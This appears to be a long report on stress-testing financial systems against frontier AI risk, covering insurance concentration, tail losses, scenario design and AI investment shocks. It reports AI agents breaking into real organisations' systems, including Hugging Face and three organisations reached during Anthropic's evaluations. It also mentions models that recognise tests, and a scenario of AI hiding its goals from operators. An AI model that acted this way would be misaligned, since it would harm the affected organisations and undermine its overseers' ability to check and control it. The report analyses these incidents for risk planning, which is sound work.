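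In an invented example, 100 firms each have a 1 per cent chance every year of an AI failure that costs £100 million. In one version, every firm has its own system, and the failures are independent. In the other, all the firms use one provider, so any failure affects all of them.

| | Separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss per firm | £1m | £1m |
| Average annual loss for all firms | £100m | £100m |
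| Chance of any failure in a year | 63% | 1% |
| One-in-200-year loss for all firms | £400m | £10bn |
| Chance of four years with no losses | 2% | 96% |

The one-in-200-year loss is 25 times as large when the firms share a provider as when they use separate systems, although each firm's own risk is the same. After four years, the firms with separate systems would almost certainly have some losses to study, while those sharing a provider would probably have none, even though their arrangement is more dangerous.

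Real firms fall somewhere between the two. They may use several AI providers that all rent space in the same data centres. Leung and colleagues think the clearest new limit on what private insurers can cover is reliance on a few foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers may absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers.

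### Extreme losses

Independent losses are also hard to average meaningfully if a few of them are enormous. Adding the tallest person in the world to a room of 100 people hardly changes their average height, but adding the richest raises their average wealth so much that it no longer describes anyone else in the room.

Statisticians measure this with a tail index, α. For large losses, the probability of exceeding an amount x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α). Losses ten times as large are 100 times rarer if α is 2, but only about 4.5 times rarer if α is 0.65, so in the second case the largest losses contribute more to the total than all the smaller ones. When α is 1 or less, the average in the model is infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded losses never stabilizes, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs most of what came before.

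*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. For banks' operational losses, it cites estimates below 1 in six of eight lines of business, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant in only two. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found infinite averages in most data on cyber losses from 2008 to 2020. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found an index significantly above 1 and concluded that cyber risk as a whole is insurable, although its extremes resemble those of natural catastrophes.

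Real losses are finite because the economy is finite. A statistical model can still give a one-in-200-year loss when it has no finite average loss. But these studies reached different results for ordinary cyberattacks, which have a much longer record than frontier AI. Any estimate of extreme losses depends on a handful of the largest events, so one new catastrophe could change it greatly.

### Deep uncertainty

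Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree on how likely different outcomes are, or on the model that generates them. Gamblers at a horse race, by contrast, may disagree about which horse will win, but they agree on what a race is and which horses are running.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on how to represent the route from an AI capability to a harm. Some methods start with a disaster and trace its possible causes, while others start with a first failure and trace its possible consequences. Two teams studying the same danger could therefore produce results that are hard to compare. Many established methods also require engineers to list in advance the ways a system can fail. That is reasonable for a pump, but a general-purpose model may fail in ways that nobody listed.

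More data would eventually reduce some of this disagreement, but authorities have to prepare in the meantime. A scenario lets them examine an outcome before anyone has settled how likely it is.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed the attack on 16 July. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company could not yet identify the model behind the attack or tell whether customers' data had been affected. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

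Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, but its disclosure did not include the cost. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) was still checking the effects on other companies. It also asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An investigation limited to that week can't measure costs that arise months later, such as legal claims or lost customers.

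When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use a model it could run on its own machines. This was the most useful lesson for other firms, and it did not depend on the size of the loss. A bank can prepare for the same problem without knowing how often it will arise.

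The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions, so their own incident records would not have included them.

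Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 1 in 23,500, but that rate is of very little use for judging the risk from an agent that answers customers' questions for a bank. Anthropic had instructed these models to break into a target and had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse. It is also unclear what to count. Anthropic described six runs and three incidents, while a single entry in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, covers them all (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)).

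Other cases in 2026 involved a breach during Google's testing of its Gemini models and an agent that reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Counting cases gives each one equal weight, although a stolen test password and a leaked medical file could do very different amounts of harm. The count also depends on what companies look for and choose to reveal. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that AI companies themselves announced many of the known cases.

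In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly concluded that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

### What could replace loss data

Incident databases contain more cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). The rise could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more attention from journalists. Jackson and colleagues add that the usual catalogues of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part, and that damage estimates differ widely between sources. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to know what would have happened without it.

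Insurance claims at least put a figure on losses. The insurer Allianz Commercial found that AI would not yet rank among its 20 largest causes of loss, even though businesses placed it second in the company's 2026 survey of risks. Allianz argues that many AI losses are recorded under other headings, such as cyber or crime, and that claims arrive late. Both explanations are plausible, but Allianz sells insurance, and the figures are also consistent with executives overestimating the danger. Some of the claims come from shareholders who accuse a company of exaggerating its use of AI, and a central bank cannot use those to judge whether payments will stop.

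*Capability evaluations* test what a model can do, so they can reveal a danger before it causes harm. They are weaker evidence of how often harm will follow, because an attacker also needs a motive, a target and a way past the target's defences. Results may also be unreliable, since models may recognise that they are being tested and developers may tune them to do well. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that current methods "were not designed for underwriting", as quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. It also asked how insurers could price the risk of the most advanced models when outsiders can't examine them (Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026)).

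Older cyber-loss data are more useful for estimating severity than frequency. A day-long payments outage costs a bank about the same whether a person or an AI agent caused it. But analysts can't use records of attacks by people to predict how many attacks AI agents will make, or how many banks they will hit at once.

Expert elicitation collects experts' judgements in a structured way. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends training experts to judge probabilities and choosing a varied panel so that individual biases partly cancel out. It also suggests running simulations with ranges instead of single numbers, which shows how uncertain the answer is but adds no new facts.

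Suitable experts are scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its risk models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. It used language models in place of experts for the rest. An early comparison with human estimates was promising, but no verifiable data connected an AI model's test score with an increase in risk. The two sets of estimates could therefore agree simply because they shared the same mistake.

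Insurers' behaviour is another possible guide, because they lose money when they are wrong. Since January 2026 an industry form has allowed American insurers to exclude some harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. But in December the law firm Stewarts wrote in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that exclusions that would affect a victim in Hugging Face's position were not yet widespread in cyber policies. The appearance of exclusions in general policies before cyber policies suggests that they reflect more than the level of danger. Brokers and customers would strongly resist exclusions in cyber policies, because they could make the cover almost worthless.

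Older policies may also cover AI losses that nobody considered when setting the price. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies not designed for autonomous systems. The prices of these policies contain little information about AI. Insurers price specialist AI policies separately, but they often base the price on simulated tests of the model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An authority that treated the tests and the price as separate evidence would count the same evidence twice.

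### The case for rough probabilities

Some estimates may still be useful. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the risk of reactor accidents without relying on a count of past disasters. Its engineers divided a disaster into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues take the study as a model for AI, while recognising that the parts of a reactor are much better understood than those of an AI system.

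Suppose a bank expects 20 serious AI-assisted attacks a year. Its experts think that 10 per cent will get into its network, 10 per cent of those will reach the payment system, and 5 per cent of those will stop payments for more than two days:

20 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01

The result is about one such failure every 100 years. The experts are unsure, however, and give ranges of 5 to 20 per cent for each of the first two steps and 2 to 10 per cent for the last. The estimate therefore ranges from one failure in 1,000 years with all the low values to one in about 12 years with all the high values. A range this wide would be a poor basis for a one-in-200-year capital requirement.

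The final result is still useful for choosing defences. If stronger internal barriers would halve the chance of reaching the payment system, they would also halve that result, wherever it lies in the range. The bank can compare that benefit with the cost of the barriers. Writing down the steps also shows which step's estimate most needs better evidence.

The calculation is less reliable if one change affects several steps. A more capable AI model might double the chance of success at each of the three steps, which would make the result eight times as high. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

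Partial data can also change how much weight different opinions should get. Suppose an authority gives equal weight to one expert who puts the annual probability of catastrophe at 1 in 200 and another who puts it at 1 in 5. After four years without a catastrophe, it should give the first about 70 per cent of the weight, provided the risk has stayed constant. This shift is useful, but it is not enough to dismiss the second expert. For biological weapons, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly uses the absence of recent attacks to set an upper limit on the risk so far.

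Rough probabilities work best for harms that happen often, such as attempted payment fraud. A bank can make a forecast in January, compare it with the results in March and correct its method. No one can test a forecast of a one-in-200-year event that way.

Insurers can also do business without knowing how bad the worst case might be, because they can limit what they pay. Hindustan Times reported that the reinsurer Munich Re offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while insurers specialising in AI put the potential liabilities of the largest AI companies in the tens or hundreds of billions. Munich Re needs a reasonable estimate only for losses up to its limit. A central bank has to consider losses of any size, because those that insurers don't cover still fall on somebody in the economy.

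## How a frontier AI scenario is designed

Designers of a frontier AI scenario usually begin with a decision somebody has to make. They list what is uncertain, combine the uncertainties into a few coherent futures, and write a story for each. Then they add numbers and dates, choose the participants, and use the participants' first answers to change the events in a second round.

The British government has published a detailed account of the earlier steps. In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, partly to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed to *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). GO-Science did not publish the scenarios until April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026, so readers can now compare the scenarios' assumptions with what happened.

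### The decision and the drivers

Suppose a central bank has to decide whether banks should pay for a shared back-up payment system. The scenario designers can leave out anything that doesn't affect that decision, such as what AI does to schools. They need some futures in which payments stop and some in which the back-up would be a waste of money.

GO-Science had a broader purpose, because it was writing for every government department. It suggested that a department could use the scenarios to choose a future it wanted and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, which GO-Science calls backcasting. A department could also test a policy in each of the five futures, or check whether a plan would still work after a sudden shock. GO-Science warned that the scenarios might not suit every policy question in their published form.

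A driver is something that matters to the decision and could turn out in several ways. GO-Science first listed 27 uncertainties, such as limits on computing power and the public's attitude to AI, and then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties":

- what AI systems can do;
- who owns them and who can get access to them;
- how safe they are;
- how widely people and businesses use them;
- whether countries cooperate or come into conflict.

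It put changes that it considered fairly certain, such as some further improvement in the best models, into the background of all five scenarios.

The central bank would choose drivers closer to its own decision. In this invented example it has five, with three levels each.

| Driver | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the best models can do for an attacker | Find familiar kinds of flaw | Find new kinds and write attacks | Run whole attacks unaided |
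| Who may use those models | Vetted organisations | Paying customers | Anyone |
| How many criminal groups use them | A few | Dozens | Hundreds |
| How long banks take to repair a serious flaw | Days | Weeks | Months |
| How many of the ten largest banks share the same payment software | Two | Five | Nine |

### From 243 combinations to a handful

Five drivers with three levels each give 243 combinations. That is too many scenarios for anyone to write or for a bank to read.

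Designers can shorten the list of combinations by looking for pairs of levels that contradict each other. If only vetted organisations may use the best models, it seems impossible for hundreds of criminal groups to be using them. Ruling out that pair removes the 27 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 levels of the other three drivers) that contain it and leaves 216. The five drivers form ten pairs, each with nine pairs of levels, so designers can check the whole list with 90 judgements. GO-Science used a version of this method, called general morphological analysis.

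Each of those judgements can be wrong. If thieves stole and sold a copy of a model restricted to vetted organisations, hundreds of criminal groups could be using it. The 27 discarded combinations include every future in which the restriction failed in this way, and a central bank would particularly want to study those. Designers should write down why they ruled out each pair and ask someone outside the team to look for exceptions.

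GO-Science gave each of its five drivers only two levels, both extreme, and admitted that this was unrealistic. This gives 32 possible combinations, and ruling out any one pair of levels from different drivers removes eight of them. The office's checks left 13. Experts then voted, which helped the office choose five that it considered sufficiently diverse and interesting. It then restored some detail by scoring every scenario from 1 to 5 on each driver.

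| Scenario (2023) | What happens | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open models cause harm through misuse and accidents | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs and the public objects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some made for crime | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
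| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Society depends on systems that nobody can fully test | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Narrowing the set to five scenarios left gaps that can be seen in the scores. International cooperation never scores above 3, because GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures. A department could not use the set to find out whether its plan would be unnecessary in a more cooperative world. The only scenario with weak AI is also fairly safe, so no scenario covers a future in which progress slows but criminals still do great damage with the models they have.

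A vote also tends to favour futures that make good stories. The central bank could instead sort its 216 combinations by what each implies for the back-up system. Perhaps banks restore payments within two days without the back-up in 150 combinations, the back-up solves the problem in 50, and it fails too in the other 16 because it runs the same software. One scenario from each group would be more useful for this decision than the three most popular. The size of a group does not show how likely it is, and the group of 16 could be the most important.

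### Narrative, numbers and dates

A scenario needs to explain how the world reaches a given combination of levels. GO-Science required each scenario to describe the years leading up to 2030 as well as the end state. It left out any new British government policy so that departments could test their own ideas against the scenarios. This made all five futures difficult ones, and GO-Science acknowledged that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030.

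The central bank's story might begin with the theft of a restricted model in March 2028. By April a criminal group has used it to find a flaw in the payment software that nine of the ten largest banks share. The designers then need numbers, because one bank could take "serious disruption" to mean two hours and another two weeks. They might specify that the supplier needs 36 hours to produce a fix and that 60 per cent of payments stop in the meantime.

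The story also needs a date, which determines how capable the models are, and a duration. A five-day crisis in 2028 could require very different defences from one in 2030.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gave the OECD four scenarios that differ mainly in how capable AI becomes. Each scenario includes estimates for several kinds of task. The software estimates use METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, starting at about 137 minutes and doubling every seven months.

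| OECD scenario | Rule for the projection | Software tasks by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Growth stops at twice the starting point | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

Hobbs and colleagues called the 10 per cent in the last rule "relatively arbitrary", and the scenario's arrival date depends heavily on it. They calculated that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 per cent faster, in 2034 if 3 per cent faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

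The arithmetic explains why the date moves so much. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ 0.10 = 70 months

With a 30 per cent reduction, the limit is 7 ÷ 0.30, or about 23 months. At the limit, the formula produces an infinitely long task, which has no practical meaning. The curve is useful for illustrating fast progress but not for predicting a date.

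The OECD paper has more detail on capability than the British one. It scores nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects, and adds variations such as "Forgetful AI", in which models solve difficult problems but struggle to learn anything new after training. The OECD scenarios do not specify who can use the models or how well banks defend themselves, so a central bank could use one of the four for its capability driver but would still have to work out the other drivers itself.

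Neither body assigned probabilities to its scenarios. GO-Science presented its five as possibilities to plan for, and Hobbs and colleagues thought the future too uncertain to estimate likelihoods. Giving each of five scenarios a 20 per cent chance would be a mistake, because the average outcome would then depend on how many scenarios were written. If a bank loses nothing in one scenario and £100 million in another, its average loss is £50 million. Adding a second harmless scenario would lower the average to about £33 million without changing the danger to the bank.

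### Participants and the second round

The choice of participants depends on whose reactions could change the outcome. For the payments scenario, the central bank would want the software supplier to take part as well as the banks, because otherwise each bank could assume that the supplier would help it first.

The choice of whom to consult also affects which problems receive attention. GO-Science commissioned a small study of public views on its five scenarios. Participants put safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. A group of software developers might have reacted differently.

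In the first round, each of the ten banks says how it would respond. Suppose each plans to hire 40 specialists from the same security company and expects to restore payments in two days. Together they need 400 specialists, but the company has only 150. In the second round, the organisers tell each bank that it will get 15. Each bank still needs 80 days of specialists' time (40 × 2), so restoring payments will now take more than five days.

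The banks must then choose again. Some might install the supplier's fix without testing it, and others might disconnect from the payment system, which would stop employers from paying wages to those banks' customers. The organisers can hold further rounds until the banks' choices stop changing, although most exercises will run out of time first.

### How the 2023 scenarios compare with events

GO-Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team rewrote all the evidence but kept the 2023 method and most of the drivers. The main change was to treat job losses and AI use as separate drivers, which brought the total to six.

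The assumptions about capability dated fastest. At the low end of the 2023 scale, AI in 2030 would still work by "call and response" under human oversight, but AI agents had already gone well beyond that by 2026. GO-Science cited METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI could complete had risen from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 39 minutes. GO-Science cautioned that these were software tasks at partial reliability and did not imply the same independence in other work.

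"AI Disappoints" looks least like the world of 2026, since spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. It could still become more accurate by 2030, and two of the new scenarios include a fall in AI markets in 2028.

The 2023 forecast that a few companies would stay in the lead was broadly right, but treating access as either controlled or open was too simple. By 2026 a few companies controlled the strongest models, but anyone could download models of equal ability about three months later. A bank might therefore face attackers using a model as capable as the best one from three months earlier, even if every leading company restricted its newest model.

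GO-Science also changed some scores substantially. It had given "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" a 4 for safety, although nobody in that scenario could fully evaluate the AI systems. Its successor, "Take-Off", in which AI systems hide their real goals from their operators, scores 1. The scores are best read as rough guides, since the 2026 report gives another scenario, "Slow Burn", an access score of 3 in one place and 2 in another.

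"Open Frontier", one of the 2026 scenarios, fills a gap left in 2023. In it, progress slows but powerful models are available to everyone, and attackers generally outpace defenders. The Department of Health and Social Care left this scenario out when it adapted the 2026 set. It assumed AI would be highly capable and kept the three scenarios with the most advanced systems, because it wanted to know how the health service would use such systems. That was sensible for its question, but a central bank studying cyberattacks would probably find "Open Frontier" more useful than any of those three.

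### What makes a scenario "severe but plausible"

A severe but plausible scenario does enough damage to reveal weaknesses and could happen by a credible route. Civil-emergency planners use a related standard, the reasonable worst case. Designers can make a scenario severe enough by increasing the damage until it reveals weaknesses. Plausibility is harder to judge without past crises for comparison, so designers need other kinds of evidence.

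*A causal pathway* sets out every step between the present and the harm. For the payments scenario, somebody must steal the model, use it to find a flaw, get into several banks and stop payments before anyone installs a fix. If one step is impossible and there is no way round it, the scenario fails. Setting out the steps is useful for ruling out impossible scenarios, but less useful for separating likely ones from merely possible ones, because a chain of believable steps can still be improbable. If a scenario has eight steps and each has an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of only 17 per cent. A long, detailed scenario can nevertheless seem more convincing than a short one.

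*Demonstrated capabilities* show that somebody has already carried out a particular step, at least in a test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together results from two years of testing that began in November 2023. Real attacks also provide evidence. According to GO-Science, Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Such evidence establishes a minimum for what models can do, but it cannot show what they will be unable to do in 2028. GO-Science also noted in a 2023 companion paper that there were no universally agreed measures of particularly dangerous characteristics.

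*Expert challenge* means asking informed people to find fault with the scenario. GO-Science relied heavily on this method in 2023, calling a scenario plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, had a larger group review the results, and published arguments for and against each scenario, which readers can examine in a way they could not examine a vote. The experts mostly expected one of the two middle scenarios, but Hobbs and colleagues still concluded that the evidence could not exclude any of the four, which ranged from a standstill to AI that surpasses people at most mental work.

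Experts' views on what is plausible can also change quickly. In its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science reported that many experts saw few plausible routes from AI to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. By 2026, its own key findings included "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene.

The three methods work best together. Designers can write out the pathway, mark each step as seen in a real attack, seen only in a test, or assumed, and then ask experts to challenge the assumed steps. In the payments scenario, the theft of the model and the slow repair might be the only two steps without direct evidence. The central bank would still not know how likely the scenario is, but it would know which two assumptions it was asking banks to accept.

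### Starting from the bad outcome

For its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk, the European Central Bank used a reverse stress test, which starts from a loss and works back to events that could cause it. The ECB asked each of the 110 banks it supervises directly to write its own scenario, in which geopolitical events reduced its CET1 capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. It did not intend the results to change the capital guidance it gives to individual banks.

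The method makes it harder for a bank to dismiss a scenario as irrelevant to its business. A lender to exporters might describe a trade war, while a bank with many foreign branches might describe sanctions. An authority could use the same approach to find AI dangers that its staff had not imagined.

However, the choice of outcome limits what the exercise can reveal. For Harbour Bank, the invented lender with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a fall of 3 percentage points in its capital ratio means losing about £3 billion if those assets stay the same. A collapse in AI investment might cause that loss through bad loans and falling share prices. If a two-day payments failure costs £50 million, it would take 60 of them to lose £3 billion, so the bank would probably leave them out. An authority concerned about payments should fix a different outcome, such as five days in which customers cannot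 receive their wages.

The answers to a reverse test may also be implausible. A bank that wants to look safe could choose a war involving every major economy and imply that nothing smaller would hurt it. Supervisors can ask for the least extraordinary chain of events that would do the same damage, then check its steps by the other three methods. They can't rank the banks by their answers, because the banks' scenarios differ, but they can look for weaknesses that several banks share, such as a supplier that appears in 30 scenarios.

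### Three design faults

*The capability assumption is out of date before the exercise ends.* Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. In their slowest scenario, models in mid-2030 can complete 4-hour software tasks. METR's figure for February 2026 was already 12 hours, three times as long. A plateau is still possible, but it would have to begin at a higher level.

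Designers can reduce this problem by describing what an attacker achieves instead of what a particular model can do. "Criminals can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack within an hour" remains usable whichever model makes it possible. GO-Science made a similar change in 2026, when it concentrated on broad outcomes by 2030 and defined even its lowest capability score as substantially better than the AI of the day. Designers can also agree in advance to revise the scenario if a test produces a particular result. The best time to revise it is the start of the second round, because a change halfway through would make the banks' answers hard to compare.

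Authorities may choose a scenario because they can model it. A central bank may have a good model of how a 40 per cent fall in technology shares would affect banks' capital, but no model of a week in which wages go unpaid. If it picks the fall in shares for that reason, it will get precise figures, but perhaps not on the danger it most needs to understand.

Hobbs and colleagues made AI projections for seven kinds of task, including mathematics, driving and using a computer, but not for cyberattack. They used the projections to make their scenarios more concrete and did not derive the scenarios from them alone. The central bank should likewise settle the story first, then use models for the parts they cover. For the rest, it should ask participants to answer in hours, numbers of staff or plain descriptions of what they would do.

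*The scenario assumes that defenders do not adapt.* Suppose a bank learns of 50 new flaws a week and repairs 30. If nothing changes, its backlog reaches 240 after 12 weeks. But a real bank would react. If it brings in AI tools after four weeks and then repairs 60 flaws a week, the backlog peaks at 80 and disappears by the end of week 12.

The designers should include the side effects of the reaction. If one repair in every 100 causes an outage, the bank that does not react can expect about four outages from its 360 repairs, and the bank that reacts can expect six from its 600. The bank that reacts is much less exposed to attackers but interrupts its own services more often.

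GO-Science sensibly left out new government policies, since departments wanted to test them, but it let other actors change their behaviour. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have the same score for AI capability, but defenders generally keep pace with attackers in "Slow Burn" and fall behind in "Open Frontier". A financial authority could run both versions with the same banks to see how much of the damage depends on the speed of repairs. It should also let the attackers adapt, for instance by moving on from banks that repair quickly to a small supplier that does not.

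## Exercises on markets and the economy

Authorities that study AI's effect on markets have to examine weak AI earnings and AI success separately, because either can cause losses for banks. A bank that lends to a data centre loses money if AI earns too little, and one that lends to a software company may lose money if AI works too well. Authorities also have to consider a sudden wave of selling by AI trading agents, which could happen whether or not AI companies make a profit.

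| Question | First event | Asset prices | Credit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What if AI investment disappoints? | Investors lower their forecasts of AI profits | AI shares fall, then other shares | Lenders charge all companies more | Companies invest less and households spend less |
| What if AI succeeds and displaces other firms? | A new model does work that customers used to buy elsewhere | Shares in the threatened companies fall | Lenders hesitate to renew those companies' loans | Threatened companies cut jobs, while companies that use AI produce more |
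| What if trading agents act alike? | Many agents react to the same news in the same way | Prices move sharply within minutes or days | Funds that borrowed to invest must repay quickly | Little changes if prices recover; investment falls if they don't |

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote that Bank of England staff were using scenarios to estimate the range of plausible effects of AI investment and adoption on the economy and the main financial markets. They were also working with other countries on simulations of trading agents. Breeden was replying, in a letter dated 1 April, to a Treasury Committee report that had called for AI-specific stress tests. The committee published her letter on 16 April, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

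The scenario work was partly a check on the Bank's existing tests. Breeden wrote that it would help ensure the Bank's wider stress testing, including system-wide exercises, covered a broad range of plausible AI outcomes. If staff found an AI scenario that hurt banks more than the recession used in the usual test, they would know the test had a gap.

### If AI investment disappoints

In July 2026 the Bank of England published a scenario in which investors decide that AI will add less to productivity and profits than they had expected. American share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, and the dollar loses value and stays low. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with a very safe borrower, widen by 3.5 percentage points. On these assumptions, staff estimated that British GDP would fall by 2.2 percentage points.

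Wider credit spreads accounted for about 50 per cent of that 2.2-point effect and lower share prices for about 36 per cent. Credit spreads matter so much because they raise borrowing costs even for companies that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a furniture maker that has to renew £100 million of loans when spreads are 3.5 points wider pays £3.5 million more in interest every year. If it postpones a new production line as a result, the builders who would have installed the line lose the work.

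The scenario contains a general market crash as well as a fall in AI shares. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so they would have to lose 90 per cent of their value to lower the index by 45 per cent on their own. If they lost 60 per cent, the other companies would have to lose 30 per cent on average.

AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reported that British GDP could fall "by as much as 2.2 percentage points". This figure is the estimate for one scenario, although "as much as" makes it sound like an upper limit. The damage could be greater if government bond markets stopped working properly. In the Bank's analysis, they continued to function well even though government debt rose relative to GDP.

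The Bank judged that British banks could withstand the scenario, because its economic effects were no worse than those in the 2024 and 2025 stress tests. The judgement did not cover the hedge funds and private lenders that also hold AI companies' shares and debt.

Borrowing by investors could make the fall in share prices steeper. Some exchange-traded funds multiply the daily return on shares, and in the United States these funds hold around $200 billion. Suppose they all aim to double the return, so they have $400 billion invested in shares. If prices drop by 5 per cent in a day, the shares are worth $380 billion and the funds' own money falls to $180 billion. To get back to twice their own money, the funds must sell $20 billion of shares that same day, when prices are already falling. Hedge funds were a larger concern for the Bank because their borrowing from banks to trade shares had grown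 by about 40 per cent in a year.

### The growth of AI debt

The July estimate describes an AI industry that still had fairly little debt. The five largest builders of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of 2025 they accounted for only 3 per cent of outstanding investment-grade dollar debt, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. But they issued over 15 per cent of new debt in that market between January and early May 2026. Forecasts of their capital spending in 2028 rose from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion in about six months.

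By November the Bank was more worried. Hyperscalers were on course to issue at least $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice the previous year's amount and about 8 per cent of all investment-grade company bonds issued that year, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reported a much larger figure from the same Bank report. It covers hyperscalers' existing debt as well as commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts, such as leases and guarantees, which together come to $4 trillion.

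In September, the FPC had put AI-linked borrowing worldwide at about $450 billion, roughly twice the 2025 level (Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*). That figure covers more borrowers than November's $305 billion, so the lower number does not mean that borrowing had slowed.

Off-balance-sheet commitments are the hardest to assess. Suppose a hyperscaler guarantees the rent on a data centre that another company built with a $10 billion loan. The guarantee costs the hyperscaler nothing as long as the tenant pays. If AI revenue falls short of expectations, the tenant may stop paying, and the hyperscaler would have to cover the rent just as its own income is falling.

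Some of the industry's revenue also depends on money the industry itself supplies. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a large customer. The July report warned that such arrangements make many AI companies' earnings forecasts more likely to fall together.

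Lenders also face a timing problem, because much of the debt runs for more than ten years and a data centre can become outdated sooner if it can't support the latest chips. A lender might then have five years left on a loan secured on a building that no longer attracts tenants at the original rent.

Worries about AI companies lowered the main share indices by around 4 to 6 per cent over three months in the autumn of 2026, with limited effects on other markets, as Milliken and Seers reported. Some hedge funds made the price swings larger by reducing their borrowing. This is weak evidence about the effects of a 45 per cent fall, because a lender may demand more collateral only when a fund has lost a fifth of its value.

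### The AI shock in the private-markets exercise

The Bank of England's second SWES, set out in *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), combines an AI shock with several other shocks in a global recession lasting five years. In the first year, world trade fragments, energy prices jump and companies run short of technology hardware. In the second, Bank Rate reaches 7 per cent. During the recovery, from the third year to the fifth, British output grows by only 0.7 per cent a year.

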